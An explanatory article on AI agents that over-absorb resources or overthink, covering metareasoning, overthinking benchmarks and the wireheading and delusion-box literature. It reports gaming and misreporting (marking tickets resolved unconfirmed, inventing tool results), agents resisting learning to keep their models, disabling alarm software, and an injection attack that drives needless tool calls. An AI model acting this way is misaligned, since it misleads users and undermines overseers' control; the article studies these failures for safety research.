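# Self-absorbing goals in AI systems: when a task consumes an agent's resources and crowds out its environment

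## What it means for a goal to absorb an agent

An AI agent can become so occupied with one task that it uses more and more of its time, computation or money on it and responds less and less to everything else. "Self-absorbing goal" is a descriptive label for a goal that has this effect, not an established technical term, and researchers discuss the behaviour under other names. Those who study how language models reason call one version of it overthinking. In AI safety the usual terms are runaway optimisation, where a system pushes one quantity ever higher, and instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different aims would want many of the same means. Philosophers of action and designers of planning software write about intention reconsideration, which concerns when an agent should stop and ask whether to continue with a plan it has adopted. Goal reasoning is the branch of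 AI research on agents that choose and change their own goals.

Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, came close to describing absorption in full. Drawing on the psychology of self-control, he argued that an autonomous agent has to avoid getting stuck on a goal even when the goal matters and the work is going well. An absorbed agent may be doing its task very well, and the problem is the effect on everything outside the task.

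### The agent, its goals and what it spends

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and carries it out. Its actions change the environment, but the environment also changes on its own. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes the actions an agent controls from those that happen in its environment regardless. For example, a self-driving car controls its speed and steering, but not pedestrians or the weather. An agent that stops observing its environment therefore relies on information that goes out of date, however accurate it was at the start.

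An LLM agent runs on a large language model and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Its cycle is a software loop. A surrounding program, often called the harness, shows the model the task and the history so far. The model writes out some reasoning and requests a tool, then the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the history. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found this loop in nine of them.

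A goal drives the loop. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In Muraven's example, a person texts an acquaintance in order to make a friend, and wants a friend in order to feel connected to others. Software agents can also form such chains. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Steve Omohundro's account of basic AI drives, describes agents that derive instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, from their final goal. Either kind of goal can absorb an agent. An agent whose final goal is to prove a theorem might spend all day on the theorem, or all day improving its proof-search program. It may keep working on the program long after the improvements have stopped helping.

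A resource is anything limited that a task uses up, such as time, computation, attention, money, access, energy or matter. Deliberation uses the same resources as action. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent is always deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use, and how much risk to accept, in making its decisions. An ordinary computer process doesn't decide this because the operating system sets its limits.

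### Three tests

A goal is self-absorbing when all of the following hold.

1. Growing share: the task takes a growing share of the agent's resources.
2. Fading observation: what the agent observes changes its next step less and less.
3. No inner stop: nothing in the agent ends the process.

The growing-share test concerns the proportion of an agent's budget that a task takes. If the budget doubles and the task still takes 60% of it, the task has not absorbed anything. If the task already takes 99%, its share can barely grow, so what matters is how the share reached that level.

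Fading observation is harder to measure. One way is to compare how often the agent changes course after an event with how often it does so when nothing has happened. If the two rates are nearly equal, the event has little effect on the agent. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades coding agents' transcripts for something similar on a scale from 0 to 10, where the top band means complete detachment from environmental feedback. Its definition covers two distinct failures: an agent may not seek the information it needs, or it may receive the information and not use it.

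For the third test, "in the agent" has to include the harness as well as the model, so a turn limit in the harness counts as an inner stop. A person who shuts the agent down does not count, and neither does the hope that the task will finish. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source code that keeps calling a model as long as the model's replies request web searches. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but the paper classes it as infinite because no cap on calls or time forces it to end. The same reasoning applies to a search for a proof that ends only on success, since it may never succeed.

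Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 LLM agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them, fewer than 1% of the projects. They analysed code without observing agents run, and they excluded cases where the code does not reveal why an agent makes no progress. The figure therefore counts loops that lack limits in the code, not agents that became absorbed in a task. Developers seem to add limits as they go. *Harness Engineering* records that even the simplest agent it covers gained a time limit and a cap on consecutive malformed replies.

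*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for text generation. It separates output that runs too long but stays on the task and still stops normally from output that no longer reliably follows the task or no longer converges on an end. A proof search that never leaves its subject and never finishes would fall into the second category solely because it doesn't stop.

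### A proof and a server's alarms

Suppose an agent must work on a hard mathematical proof and watch a server's alarms, with 100 units of computation an hour to split between them. Checking all the alarms once takes 4 units, and the agent spaces its checks evenly. It starts with 60 units on the proof and 40 on the alarms. Because the proof always has another promising lemma and the alarms stay quiet, the agent moves a little more computation to the proof each hour.

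| Units on the proof | Units on the alarms | Passes per hour | Longest wait before the agent reads an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 24 minutes |
| 96 | 4 | 1 | 1 hour |
| 99 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 hours |

From the top row to the bottom, the proof gains 65% more computation and the watch loses nearly all of its computation. The tradeoff is most uneven in the last step, where going from 96 units to 99 gives the proof about 3% more computation but makes the longest wait four times as long.

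Suppose an alarm goes off because the server's disk will be full in two hours. At 60/40, the agent reads the warning within six minutes, pauses the proof, puts most of its computation into clearing the disk, and later returns to the lemma. At 99/1, the disk may well be full before the agent looks. If it then drops the proof and deals with the server, it was slow but still acts on what it observes. If it notes the alarm and goes back to the lemma, checking more often would not have helped.

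The 99/1 split would be harmless, and probably right, if the agent had a rule that any new alarm interrupts the proof at once, using negligible resources. The agent would then no longer have to check repeatedly for alarms. People seem to work in a similar way. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) describes how they keep monitoring their surroundings while pursuing one goal, and switch when a cue signals a more pressing one. It also warns that a system with nothing like human fatigue may pursue goals to excess.

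The alarm watch has no natural end either, but it is not self-absorbing. Sifakis distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can reach and set aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect continuously, such as never colliding or keeping resource use within limits. In the example, the goal that takes over is proving a theorem, which is transient, while watching a server is invariant. An invariant goal could also take over, as in Foster's own illustration, where an agent monitors a cloud deployment, responds to an anomaly by renting more machines and running diagnostic tools, and exceeds its budget before anyone sees the cost.

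### Inward and outward forms

The agent at 99/1 shows the inward form of absorption. It has withdrawn into computation, and it takes nothing from anyone but does harm through neglect. In the outward form, the agent takes over its surroundings and uses them for the task. The same agent might notice that the server it is watching has idle processors, move part of the proof search onto them, and then switch off the alarm software because that uses processor time too. A well-known extreme example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

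The fading-observation test needs a narrower reading for the outward form. An agent that is taking over machines closely tracks which ones are free, and those observations constantly change its next step. But they change only how it pursues the task, while an alarm, a complaint or another user's job no longer affects whether it continues. The inward form can also lead to the outward one, because computation needs hardware and electricity, and an agent that keeps increasing its computation will eventually run out of its own.

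### Hard cases

Suppose a program is told to spend a week thinking about one question, using all of its computation and looking at nothing else. Its goal is not self-absorbing, because somebody chose that allocation, the share does not grow, and the run ends after seven days. The goal would begin to look self-absorbing if the program could extend its own deadline and kept doing so. Heavy internal computation is normal for current systems. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, examined eight customer-service episodes and found that reasoning made up 86% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that the agent produced. The other 14% were tool calls and replies, which are all that anyone outside sees.

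During an operation, a surgeon gives the patient nearly all of their attention and ignores the telephone. But a drop in blood pressure changes the surgeon's next movement at once, a fire alarm probably would too, and the operation ends when the wound is closed. Muraven treats this kind of shielding as part of competent goal pursuit, since an agent that follows every distraction finishes nothing. So the fading-observation test has to concern observations that ought to make a difference. It can't be entirely neutral about what matters, because someone has to judge that the server's disk, unlike the telephone, could not wait.

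An attacker can trick an agent into wasteful work. MITRE, an American research organisation, added this attack to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in March 2026 under the name *Agentic Resource Consumption*. The attacker slips instructions into the agent's input, or into data that its tools will retrieve, and the agent then makes expensive and needless tool calls. MITRE's examples include orders to summarise a text a thousand times and to translate a paragraph into fifty languages. The attacker may also push the agent into repeatedly delegating tasks to itself. According to the parent entry, *Cost Harvesting*, the attacker aims to run up the victim's bill, whereas a hijacker wants the computing power for his own use. MITRE grades the agent attack "Feasible", while it grades many other entries "Demonstrated" or "Realized".

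Whether an agent with a goal planted by an attacker counts as absorbed depends on the work. Writing a thousand summaries is wasteful, but the agent is free again after the last one. Self-delegation can meet all three tests, because each round creates the next and crowds out other work, unless a limit in the harness stops it. The goal's hostile origin doesn't affect the definition, but it matters for the remedy, since the attack starts with an agent that is too responsive to what it reads.

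*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of trials on deployed agents with access to email, a chat service and files, includes a borderline case. Someone other than the owner told two agents to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The instruction set no end point, so the exchange meets the no-inner-stop test. It is doubtful that it meets the other two, because the agents used very little, under 7,000 tokens a day, and each message plainly shaped the next reply. When one of the same agents was asked to keep checking a file system until nothing changed, it waited about three minutes, declared the system stable and stopped.

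### Three neighbouring ideas

A usefully persistent agent works through setbacks but still stops when it has a good enough reason. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the work it is meant to measure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. Goal drift is an unintended change in the goal itself, whereas a self-absorbing goal can stay the same throughout. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, the goal drifted when the two chatting agents began to design a coordination protocol.

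Users complain about parts of this problem separately. Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit posts into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that run on or sit idle without progress. Reward hacking, which they called "deceptive optimization", made up 1.9%, and failure to adapt when circumstances change made up 0.5%. These shares of complaints are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. When the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the number who had encountered each problem was unrelated to its ranking on Reddit. The 0.5% figure may be low partly because users notice a runaway bill more easily than an event the agent ignored.

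## Thinking that displaces acting

An agent can neglect its surroundings by thinking for too long. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this with three robots that each have to get a spare battery out of a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out and brings the bomb along. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would move the bomb too. Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the wagon's wheels, when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore,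 when the bomb explodes.

Dennett's R1 failed by thinking too little, so he wasn't recommending haste. R2D1 sensibly aimed to ignore irrelevant implications, but it examined every implication to decide which ones to ignore, and this took as long as the deductions it was supposed to avoid. To stop thinking in time, an agent has to leave most of what it knows unexamined, without first examining all of it to decide what to leave.

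Dennett calls this the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined the term for the narrower problem of describing, in logic, everything that an action leaves unchanged. A program that works by deduction needs a rule that a blue block stays blue when the robot moves it, another that it stays blue when the robot picks it up, and so on for every property and every action. Dennett uses the term more broadly, for the problem of applying the right knowledge before it is too late. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, discusses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's reply that the problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. Even if Dreyfus is right, a robot still needs some way to treat the bomb as more relevant than the colour of the walls.

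Dennett observes that people plan sloppily and avoid most disasters by remembering familiar mistakes and checking their progress often. This suggests a more practical approach, in which an agent replaces much of its prediction with checks. For example, R1 could have looked back at the wagon as it left the room.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the decision to stop thinking on a mathematical footing in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, such as choosing what to think about and for how long. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the thinking. For a computation *c*:

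VOC(*c*) = E[*V* after *c*] − *V* now − cost(*c*)

*V* now is the expected worth of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. E[*V* after *c*] is the average worth of the best action once the agent has the result of computation *c* and has done any further worthwhile thinking. The cost includes that further thinking. The agent should stop and act when no available computation has a positive value. Eric Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman used a very similar measure, the expected value of computation, in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*.

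Under the formula, thinking has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. R1D1's proof about the walls had negative value from the start because it could not have changed R1D1's plan.

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is worth 10, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. Without more information, both have an expected value of 10. The agent can run an internal simulation that correctly predicts B's value 70% of the time. Half the time, the simulation predicts that B is worth 20. B is then worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 on average, so the agent picks it. Otherwise the agent picks A and gets 10. The average is 12, so the simulation adds 2. The agent can also go and look, which reveals B's value for certain. It then gets 20 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 15, so looking adds 5. Neither gain accounts for the resources used to simulate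 or look.

| Cost of thinking | Cost of looking | Act now | Think, then act | Look, then act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Look |
| 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | Think |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 11 | Look |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Act |

The agent should act at once if thinking takes 2 or more units and looking takes 5 or more. Otherwise it should look if looking takes less than 3 units more than thinking, and think if the difference is larger. Doing both never helps here, because a look is still worth 3 units after the simulation, whatever the prediction. The agent would therefore look anyway if looking takes less than 3 units, which makes the simulation a waste, and it should not look after simulating if looking takes more.

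The downside of looking is often harder to estimate than the downside of thinking. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies this cost-benefit view to agents that operate a screen, notes that getting an observation may require an interaction, and that a tool may change things as well as return information. For example, clicking a button to see what it does can submit the form. The downside of thinking also depends on the world outside. In Dennett's story, a minute's thought does almost no harm until the minute in which the bomb goes off, and the agent has to observe the clock to know which minute that is. An agent that has stopped observing will therefore tend to misjudge when to stop thinking.

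### Deciding how long to decide

Before running the simulation, the agent has to estimate how accurate the simulation will be and how much it will lose by delaying. Making that estimate takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make it, which starts a regress. An agent that spends 2 units working out whether to simulate has already used up everything the simulation could gain. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that already reasons well may do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would have reached the same answer with less computation.

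One way to avoid an endless regress of decisions about how long to think is to fix the time for one of them. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, by Horvitz and Breese, divides an agent's time between solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and deciding how to split time between those two. It treats the time for that last decision as a constant.

Another is to look only one step ahead and ask whether a single further computation, followed at once by action, would raise the expected net result. Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever this one-step rule recommends more thinking, the optimal policy does too. The rule therefore errs towards stopping too early. In the choice between A and B, for example, suppose that looking is impossible, each simulation subtracts 0.5 from the result, and separate runs make independent errors. After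 one run, a second run alone can never improve the choice, because it either confirms the first or returns the agent to even odds. The one-step rule therefore stops after one run, with an average net result of 11.5. An agent that runs a second simulation, and a third if the first two disagree, averages about 11.6.

This small gain depends on the errors being independent. If every run rests on the same false belief about B, the agent will get the same wrong answer each time, and more runs will only make it more confident.

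Hay and colleagues also proved that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information is worth 5 in the example, so at 0.5 per simulation the average can't exceed ten. A particular run can go on much longer. In one of their cases, the agent has to find out whether an option succeeds one time in three or two times in three. A success and a failure cancel out, so after 50 of each the agent knows no more than it did at the start. If another trial was worth its cost then, it still is. The optimal agent stops eventually with probability one, but its computations can cost more in total than the decision is worth, so a long deliberation doesn't prove that the stopping rule is bad.

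Russell and Subramanian prefer to let the designer settle most of the tradeoff between thinking and acting. By their standard, bounded optimality, the right program is the one that performs best on a given machine in a given environment, over all the situations it will meet. The designer can analyse the tradeoff once and build in a simple rule, such as checking the clock every second, so the agent never has to justify the rule under time pressure. This works less well when the designer can't foresee the agent's situations, as with a general-purpose LLM agent. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) instead gives an agent a separate stage for directing its own run. It argues that judging a growing body of work takes several steps and needs its own tools and memory. If so, the agent can spend too long in that stage as well.

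### Scoring agents for overthinking

Cuadron and colleagues tested whether too much internal reasoning harms LLM agents. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and analysed 4,018 runs (3,908 according to their results section). Some of the models were reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded each transcript for overthinking on the 0–10 scale, without information on whether the fix had succeeded.

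The grader looked for three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps making elaborate plans but carries out few of them. In rogue actions, the agent responds to an error by issuing a string of dependent steps at once, without waiting to see whether each worked. In premature disengagement, the agent declares the task finished or hopeless based on its own prediction, without checking.

An agent that trusts its internal model too much can think for too long in one case and stop too soon in another. In the choice between A and B, suppose the agent believes that its simulation is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. It then expects 14.5 from simulating. After simulating, it values a look at only 0.5, when a look is worth 3, so it skips the look and acts on its prediction.

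Models with higher scores fixed fewer issues. Among reasoning models, each extra point on the scale went with about 8 percentage points fewer solved issues, and among the others with about 16. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the scale and the others 2.2. (The paper's text calls this gap "nearly three times", but its own figures make it about 1.6 times.)

A correlation like this can show that the grader detects something associated with failure, but not that overthinking caused the failure, because a hard issue or a weak model could produce both. Cuadron and colleagues found that smaller models had higher overthinking scores within the two model families they compared by size, which fits the weak-model explanation. The grader's input also included the error messages in each transcript, which could often reveal how the run would end. The scale itself partly measures failure, since an agent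 that claims success without applying its fix gets a 10. Four expert annotators scored 20 transcripts by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the grader's. This small sample supports the claim that the grader recognises the patterns, but it isn't evidence of what the patterns cause.

The scale also leaves out part of what makes a goal self-absorbing. Under its instructions, an agent that keeps applying the same failed fix scores 0 as long as it waits for the error each time, even though the feedback doesn't change what it does.

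An experiment with OpenAI's o1 is more informative than the correlation because it compares attempts by the same model at the same issue, so neither a weak model nor a hard issue can explain the result. With its reasoning effort set to high, o1 solved 29.1% of the issues for $1,400. At low effort it solved 21.0% for $400. Cuadron and colleagues then took two low-effort attempts at each issue and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, which solved 27.3% for $800. Choosing from three attempts solved 30.3%. Picking an attempt at random would be expected to solve about 21%. The score therefore predicts which attempt is better, and developers could use it to choose between attempts. But nobody tested whether making an agent think less during a run improves its results.

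Two further results from o1 count against treating a high overthinking score as a sign of too much reasoning. The low-effort version scored higher for overthinking than the high-effort version (2.8 against 2.4). When o1 called tools through its built-in interface instead of writing out commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Some of what the grader recorded as detachment may therefore have been trouble with the command format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains the whole rise in success rate, since the same change raised o1 only from 36% to 41% on another benchmark.

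### Looking again compared with thinking longer

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary language models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of agent task. The strongest reasoning models were far better at planning, with DeepSeek-R1 producing a correct plan for 94% of problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 91%, while the best ordinary model managed 60%. But at calling a tool with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16% and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, scored 89%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the reasoning models' tendency to make up data when no real result was available. They also describe agents that wrote out several future actions along with the observations they expected, and so never collected the real ones.

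The tool result doesn't apply to reasoning models in general, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same task. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored exactly 16.22%, before and after several rounds of reflection. That looks more like a shared technical fault, perhaps in how they formatted their output, than a tendency to ignore facts.

In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues told agents either to write a thought before each action or just to act. On a web shopping task, three of the four models did better without the written thoughts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 71% to 87%. On household tasks in a simulated home, which require keeping track of objects and subgoals, the same model fell from 95% to 84% without them. Each task had only 55 problems, so a 7-point gap is only four problems, but the larger changes suggest that the value of thinking depends heavily on the task.

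In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent should use extra computation for thinking or for acting. They ran Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites. The agent completed 24% of the tasks when it reasoned before each action and 15% when it didn't, so some reasoning helped. When they also prompted the agent to reconsider after it announced that it had finished, and let it keep using the site, success rose to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of computation for longer reasoning before each action, or for sampling several actions and taking a vote, raised success by less than 3 percentage points.

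Their explanation is that another interaction can bring in new information, while longer thought "simply reorganizes" what the agent already has. The agent's behaviour fits this. Prompts to think longer changed its next action only 15% of the time, and mostly put the same subtasks in a different order. A prompt to check again after finishing changed its action about 25% of the time. In one case, the agent noticed that it had only found the right address when the task was to change it. But it may have caught that mistake by rereading its instructions rather than by learning anything new from the site, which weakens the comparison. The sample is also small, so a gain of 4 or 5 points on 62 tasks is about three tasks.

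More acting isn't always better either. Shen and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different step limits and tested them on a set of live websites. The untrained agent completed 56% of the tasks. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 59%, but training with a limit of 30 lowered it to 45% because the agent explored aimlessly. The best result, 65%, came from starting at 10 steps and gradually raising the limit to 30. The agent trained this way learned to reason less at each step as it took more steps. Sometimes it reasoned too little, as when a task called for a software project from 2022 and the agent submitted one it had noted was from 2021.

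### What happens when newer models reason more

Tests from 2026 make it harder to treat long reasoning as a symptom of absorption. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, compared ten models and found a strong negative correlation (−0.70) between the amount of reasoning and the success rate, which fits the overthinking account. But raising the effort setting within each model improved five of the ten, made no significant difference to four and harmed only one. The models that reason most may do so because they are struggling.

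The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It used up its steps on repetitive loops of reasoning and hit the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. This is probably the clearest case in these studies of thinking that displaces acting, because only the effort changed, not the model or the tasks. It still doesn't meet every test for a self-absorbing goal, since the step limit ended each run.

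*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that reasoning helped most in a changing environment, where the overthinking account would least predict a benefit. Agents worked through sets of five tasks in either a stable environment or a changing one. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing 3.4 of the five tasks to all five in the stable environment, and from 1.25 to 4.9 in the changing one. The extra reasoning led to fewer failed searches.

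One possible reason is that the agents were reasoning about what they had observed. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning by purpose and found that at higher effort, an agent can spend a smaller share of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from information it already has, and more on retrieving information, interpreting it, verifying results and recovering from errors. When reasoning was switched off, much of the interpretation appeared in the agent's visible messages instead. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore a poor indicator of whether an agent is paying attention to its environment.

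Cutting reasoning may not save money. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort in one setting and 11,652 at high effort, because the count includes failed attempts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found no reliable savings from disabling reasoning, since agents compensated with longer runs that reprocessed a growing history. Higher effort often solved more tasks overall, but it failed some that lower effort had solved, cost much more on simple tasks, and led to repeated, sometimes redundant checks.

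### When to keep thinking

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in where the missing information is. When a planning problem includes all its rules, the agent has the information it needs, and working through the consequences can improve its plan. On a website, the price or delivery date may be on a page the agent hasn't opened, and reasoning won't reveal it. In a changing environment, the agent has to both check for changes and think about what they mean for its plan.

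Longer thinking can make an answer worse even when a model has all the information it needs. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on mathematics and science problems, and found that longer reasoning sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. In about two thirds of those cases, the model appeared to have genuinely reconsidered a correct answer and abandoned it. The questions were self-contained, so the study doesn't show how often this happens to agents, which can sometimes test an answer instead of reasoning further.

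The right amount of thinking can also change in the middle of a task. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) argues against fixing a reasoning budget in advance, because planning, using tools and retrieving memories make different demands. An agent might need to think for a long time to work out why a program crashes, but hardly at all to rerun the test. The value of computation also supports adjusting the amount of thinking during a task, provided that the agent can estimate that value with little computation and updates the estimate as results come in.

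Some questions leave out a premise that the answer depends on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that reasoning models given such questions tend to fall into repetitive loops of self-doubt. If its tools allow it, an agent can get out of the loop by asking the user for the missing premise or looking it up. Otherwise, the best it can do is say what is missing and stop.

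## Goals that can be met without the outside world

An agent that overthinks usually does worse at its own task, because the task depends on facts it hasn't checked. Some objectives carry no such penalty. If an agent's score depends only on the readings that reach it, its best strategy may be to control the readings and ignore what they were meant to measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination.

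Researchers call this wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to rats that neglected eating so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes wireheading by placing a "delusion box" between an agent's sensors and its environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a short program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. Initially, the box passes all observations through unchanged.

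They then asked which of four versions of AIXI would use the box. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run it.

| Agent | What it maximises | Best use of the box | Keeps using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Replace every reward with the maximum | Yes |
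| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, where observations define success | Produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produce a sequence it can predict perfectly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | None, since its own program can't teach it about the environment | No |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *P* be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would earn without the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

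*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 from its task will switch to the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that gets 0.9 will switch when it is about 91% sure. A higher reward from the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty, because its reward for success halves with every step. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box can fake success in three, using the box is better when *P* exceeds 1/128, less than 1%.

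These agents differ in how much of the world they can still observe. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see everything else. The other two agents that use the box have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

The agent that can still observe its environment may have a reason to keep doing so. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Before using the delusion box, a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to do so, which they suggest it could secure by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Withdrawal can therefore lead an agent to interfere with its surroundings.

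Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, and Hibbard notes that they are not complete proofs. The results also concern agents that plan to maximise the signal itself. A system trained with rewards may have learned to do the task without forming a plan that involves the reward channel. The results therefore show a flaw in certain objectives, but not that every system trained by reinforcement learning will wirehead.

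### Scoring the world instead of the readings

Hibbard replied that the problem comes from defining utility over observations. He proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He illustrated this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

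In one of his two worked examples, the environment holds a true-or-false value for four steps and then redraws it at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. An agent that observes the environment is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps its delusion box on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. Faking the observation does not raise its expected score, because the score depends on the value in the environment and the agent's model includes that the box is on.

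This gives the agent only a limited reason to observe. It needs to look once every four steps, after each redraw, and would lose nothing by leaving the box on for the other three. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from observing further. A utility function like his rewards watching things that affect the goal and are hard to predict. An agent built this way to prove theorems would have no reason to fake a proof, but it could still neglect a server's alarms.

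The part of the model that the utility function refers to also matters. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. A chess program could value a winning position on the board or a sensor that reports a win. Both are preferences about the state of the world, but the second rewards tampering with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the direct incentive to tamper disappears if utility depends only on the part of the state outside the delusion. To use this result, a designer must find the board in the agent's model and separate it from the sensor, which may be very hard if the model is a neural network.

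A designer who can't write down the right utility function might let the agent learn it from rewards. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent could then manipulate what it learns. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing at chess is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0. Losing is worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But if it judges outcomes by what it will believe afterwards, it can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of +1. It values that outcome at 1, because it will then be certain that losing is good.

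Their remedy forbids any action if the rewards the agent expects from it differ from those implied by its current beliefs about its goal. Rigging the sensor breaks this rule, so the agent returns to preferring the neutral position. They also ran a small simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a rigged maximum reward, while under most settings an agent following the rule had only honest states to choose from. Both the proof and the simulation cover a single action followed by a single reward, so they don't show what happens over a long task.

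*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* sets two further conditions for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. Retraining can break the first condition. One version of a model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and the next as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist learning to preserve its old model. The paper's solution is to have the agent plan as if its current model will keep choosing its actions. This removes the incentive to resist learning, as long as the model affects the world only through those actions.

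*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the objection that Hibbard's method needs an accurate model by arguing that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a good answer for gross errors in the model, but it doesn't help when the model is accurate and the reward function computes the wrong reward from it.

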